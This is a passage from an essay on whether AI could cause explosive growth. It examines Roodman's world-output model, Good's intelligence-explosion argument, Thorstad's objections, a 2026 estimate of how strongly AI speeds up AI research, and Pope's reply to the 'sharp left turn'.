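Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* dismisses such results as a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. If the exponent on the inputs that people can accumulate is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually take over, and if it is slightly above 1, output races to infinity. The results are indeed that sensitive, but so is steady exponential growth, which needs an exponent of exactly 1. As Roodman points out, the economist Robert Solow got steady growth in his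 model by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. The exponents have to be measured, and those for ordinary industries do not favor explosive growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that φ is well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required ever more research.

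### Roodman's fit to world output

In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published Roodman's study of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model allowed growth to speed up as the economy grew, and included random shocks with lasting effects, like those of the Black Death. When he ran it from 10,000 BCE, the results varied enormously by chance. In one of the first twenty simulated histories, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in some others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

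When he started instead from actual output in 2019, he found a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063, and a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never explode. No economic forecast warrants that much confidence. Both the range and the probability reflect only the uncertainty that remains if the formula is right and holds forever.

Roodman's own test suggests that the formula isn't quite right. He repeatedly fitted the model to data up to a certain date, simulated what could come next, and checked where the real figure fell. If the model were correct, the real figures should have been scattered evenly through the simulated range. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, so growth in the nineteenth century was more abrupt than a smooth acceleration would predict. This is some evidence for Hanson's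 modes. All four figures since 1990 were low in the range, which means that growth has since been slower than the model predicts.

The good fit over earlier millennia also has less bearing on the future than it seems. Like Hanson's series, the early figures are mostly population estimates, so much of the curve reflects the old link between food and births. Roodman notes that some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he doesn't claim to know whether the present one is permanent.

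Roodman reads the infinity as a hint that the human economy is unstable, rather than taking it literally. In another version of his model, he added natural resources that production uses up. The economy took off, exhausted the resources and collapsed. Real people might change their behavior to prevent this, but the simulated people couldn't. Still, the same feedback produces an explosion in one version and a crash in the other. He concludes that some sort of economic explosion will happen if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI.

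### Good's argument

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI would cause such an explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

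Good's argument establishes that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than its designer, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the original. Good's conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly, which is again the question about r.

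Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to accept this premise. Because a long period of accelerating growth is an unusual thing to predict, he thinks the claim should start with a low probability and needs strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

### Whether better machines become harder to design

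Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time because the easy discoveries are made first. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the capacity of chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, but their research productivity fell 18-fold over that time. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

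He is right that machines wouldn't escape this, but his chip example shows that it need not prevent an explosion. Chips doubled in capacity between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, at a rate of one doubling every two years. An 18-fold rise in effort over that many doublings means each one took only about 14 percent more effort than the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that machines did all the research on chips, so that every doubling in computing speed also doubled the speed of the researchers. In a simple version that Forethought describes, the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1, and the formula becomes infinite after 4 years. If each doubling also takes 14 percent more effort than the last, the formula still becomes infinite, but after about 4.7 years.

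However, Solomonoff's model leaves out the time it takes to build a chip factory, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the process becomes only ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining, construction and power supply, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight. This seems a much stronger objection than the one about ideas. It limits the size of the speed-up, but even a tenfold speed-up would be drastic. Forethought points out that it would bring a decade of progress every year without any change in the shape of the curve.

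Thorstad also argues from physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits make endless growth impossible, but we can't infer from them how capable machines would be when growth stopped.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, for example. But the usual chess rating scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. Forethought notes that steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and there may be no fact about which scale is right. Thorstad could fairly reply that those who predict an explosion should specify a scale on which it would happen. The useful measure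 of the feedback is how much a better AI speeds up AI research, which researchers can try to estimate directly.

Thorstad finds the best-known defenses of Good's premise weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent systems, and cited how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single comparison from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. We can't infer from it whether the proportion would hold through a long series of machines.

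### How strong the feedback was in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research work for economists to attempt a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues were nine economists led by a researcher at METR, an organization that tests AI systems. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them blame conflicting definitions of "recursive self-improvement" for a lot of confusion, and they distinguish between the automation of AI research, self-sustaining acceleration and infinite capability. Good argues from the first toward the others without saying what else is needed.

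In their simplest calibration, self-sustaining acceleration occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so this number is 1.
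- **The effect of efficiency on capability:** about 6.5, when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On this estimate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
- **The effect of capability on research:** the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research productivity.

The last number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that it has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.59. Feedback that strong would multiply the progress from extra people and computing by about 2.4 in the long run, but it couldn't sustain an acceleration without them.

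Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that their paper cites vary enough to change the answer. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as one study found for the initial training of the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18 percent, and the 9 percent estimate is below it. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as another study found for the whole development process, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate is already above it.

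The evidence on productivity is just as uneven. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of roughly 4 for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Engineers at one company merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. But all these figures have been rising. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of capability on research is rising too, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

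Such an acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, and AI can reduce the computation needed for only one of them. If both need the same amount at first, reducing that one to zero only halves the total, and further progress depends on the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues think such brief accelerations are likely because they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making software run faster.

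The acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at improving algorithms but not much better at most paid work. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Measurements made inside AI companies can show whether a change is sudden, but not whether it is transformative.

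A better estimate of the product would still be only partial evidence, because it would come from measurements over a limited range. Forethought argues that whether growth heads toward infinity depends on how the feedback behaves at every later level of capability. But a turning point doesn't require infinite growth. Forethought describes a path on which progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as machines take over the work, and then settles into a much faster exponential before leveling off. The middle of that path would be a sudden break by any ordinary standard.

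### Human culture as a precedent

Some writers on AI risk think evolution has already produced one such break. Natural selection improved brains slowly for hundreds of millions of years, and then humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time. They expect AI training, also a slow process, to eventually produce a system that improves much faster than training could improve it. They call this the "sharp left turn".

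In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies that the human case had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of the learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

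On this account, brains had always learned quickly and did not suddenly become much better. Culture stopped what they learned from being lost. Pope sees no comparable loss in AI development. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but they also use far more computing each time. If each model used ten times as much computing as the one before, all earlier models together would have used only 11 percent as much as the newest, so recovering all of that computing would hardly change the pace of development.

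His explanation of the human case is persuasive, but the figure of 100,000 doesn't measure how fast people's circumstances changed. In Hanson's table, growth in the hunting era was only about 150 times as fast as the growth of brains before it. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that early culture developed at a small fraction of its potential speed.

Pope's claim that AI has no similar reserve is harder to assess. An AI system can work out a great deal while solving a problem, but the next model has to work it out again unless someone saves the result or trains that model on it. Before culture, animals similarly had to relearn what earlier ones had learned. Developers can already save and reuse a model's work, which reduces the waste, but nobody has shown how much remains.

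He still doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff. He thinks AI systems could cause one by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study beforehand, because people can experiment with early versions.

### Whether the ratchet still matters

Pope concludes that, in evolution and elsewhere, a past jump gives us no reason to expect another if we understand why it happened and the cause is absent now. The same reasoning applies to the ratchet when a forecaster has a mechanism. In the formula A′ = cA^r, future growth depends only on the present value of A and the constants c and r. Two civilizations with the same knowledge, machines and returns to research would therefore have the same prospects, even if one had never suffered a setback and the other had collapsed five times. As with the population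 formula, the past can help estimate the constants only if the same mechanism was at work then.

Keeping gains does matter to the mechanism. If people lose a fraction q of their ideas each year, as in the earlier model of lost techniques, the formula becomes

A′ = cA^r − qA.

When r is above 1, the stock grows only if cA^(r − 1) is greater than q. For software, q can be close to zero, because making exact copies takes almost no resources. We know this from how computers store files, not from the history of mitochondria.

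Someone who trusts none of the proposed mechanisms can still use the past as a rough guide. Coefficient Giving calls this an "ignorance perspective" and argues that, because growth has sped up greatly over history, we should give some probability to its speeding up again unless we have a deeper understanding. This is reasonable, but the argument depends on growth having accelerated, not on complexity ratcheting upward.
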